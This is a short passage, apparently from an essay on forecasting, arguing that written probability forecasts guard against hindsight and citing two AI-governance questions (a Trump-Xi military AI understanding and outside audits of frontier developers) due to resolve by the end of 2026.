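Recorded forecasts are the remaining safeguard, because people who never write down a probability can always say later that they expected what happened. Two AI questions will resolve by the end of 2026: whether Trump and Xi put their understanding on military AI in writing when they meet in mid-December, and whether frontier developers have hired outside auditors by 31 December. Two results prove little about anyone's judgement, but a forecaster who records predictions on a few dozen such questions a year would soon have a better basis for estimating the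 chances of a treaty than anyone has now.
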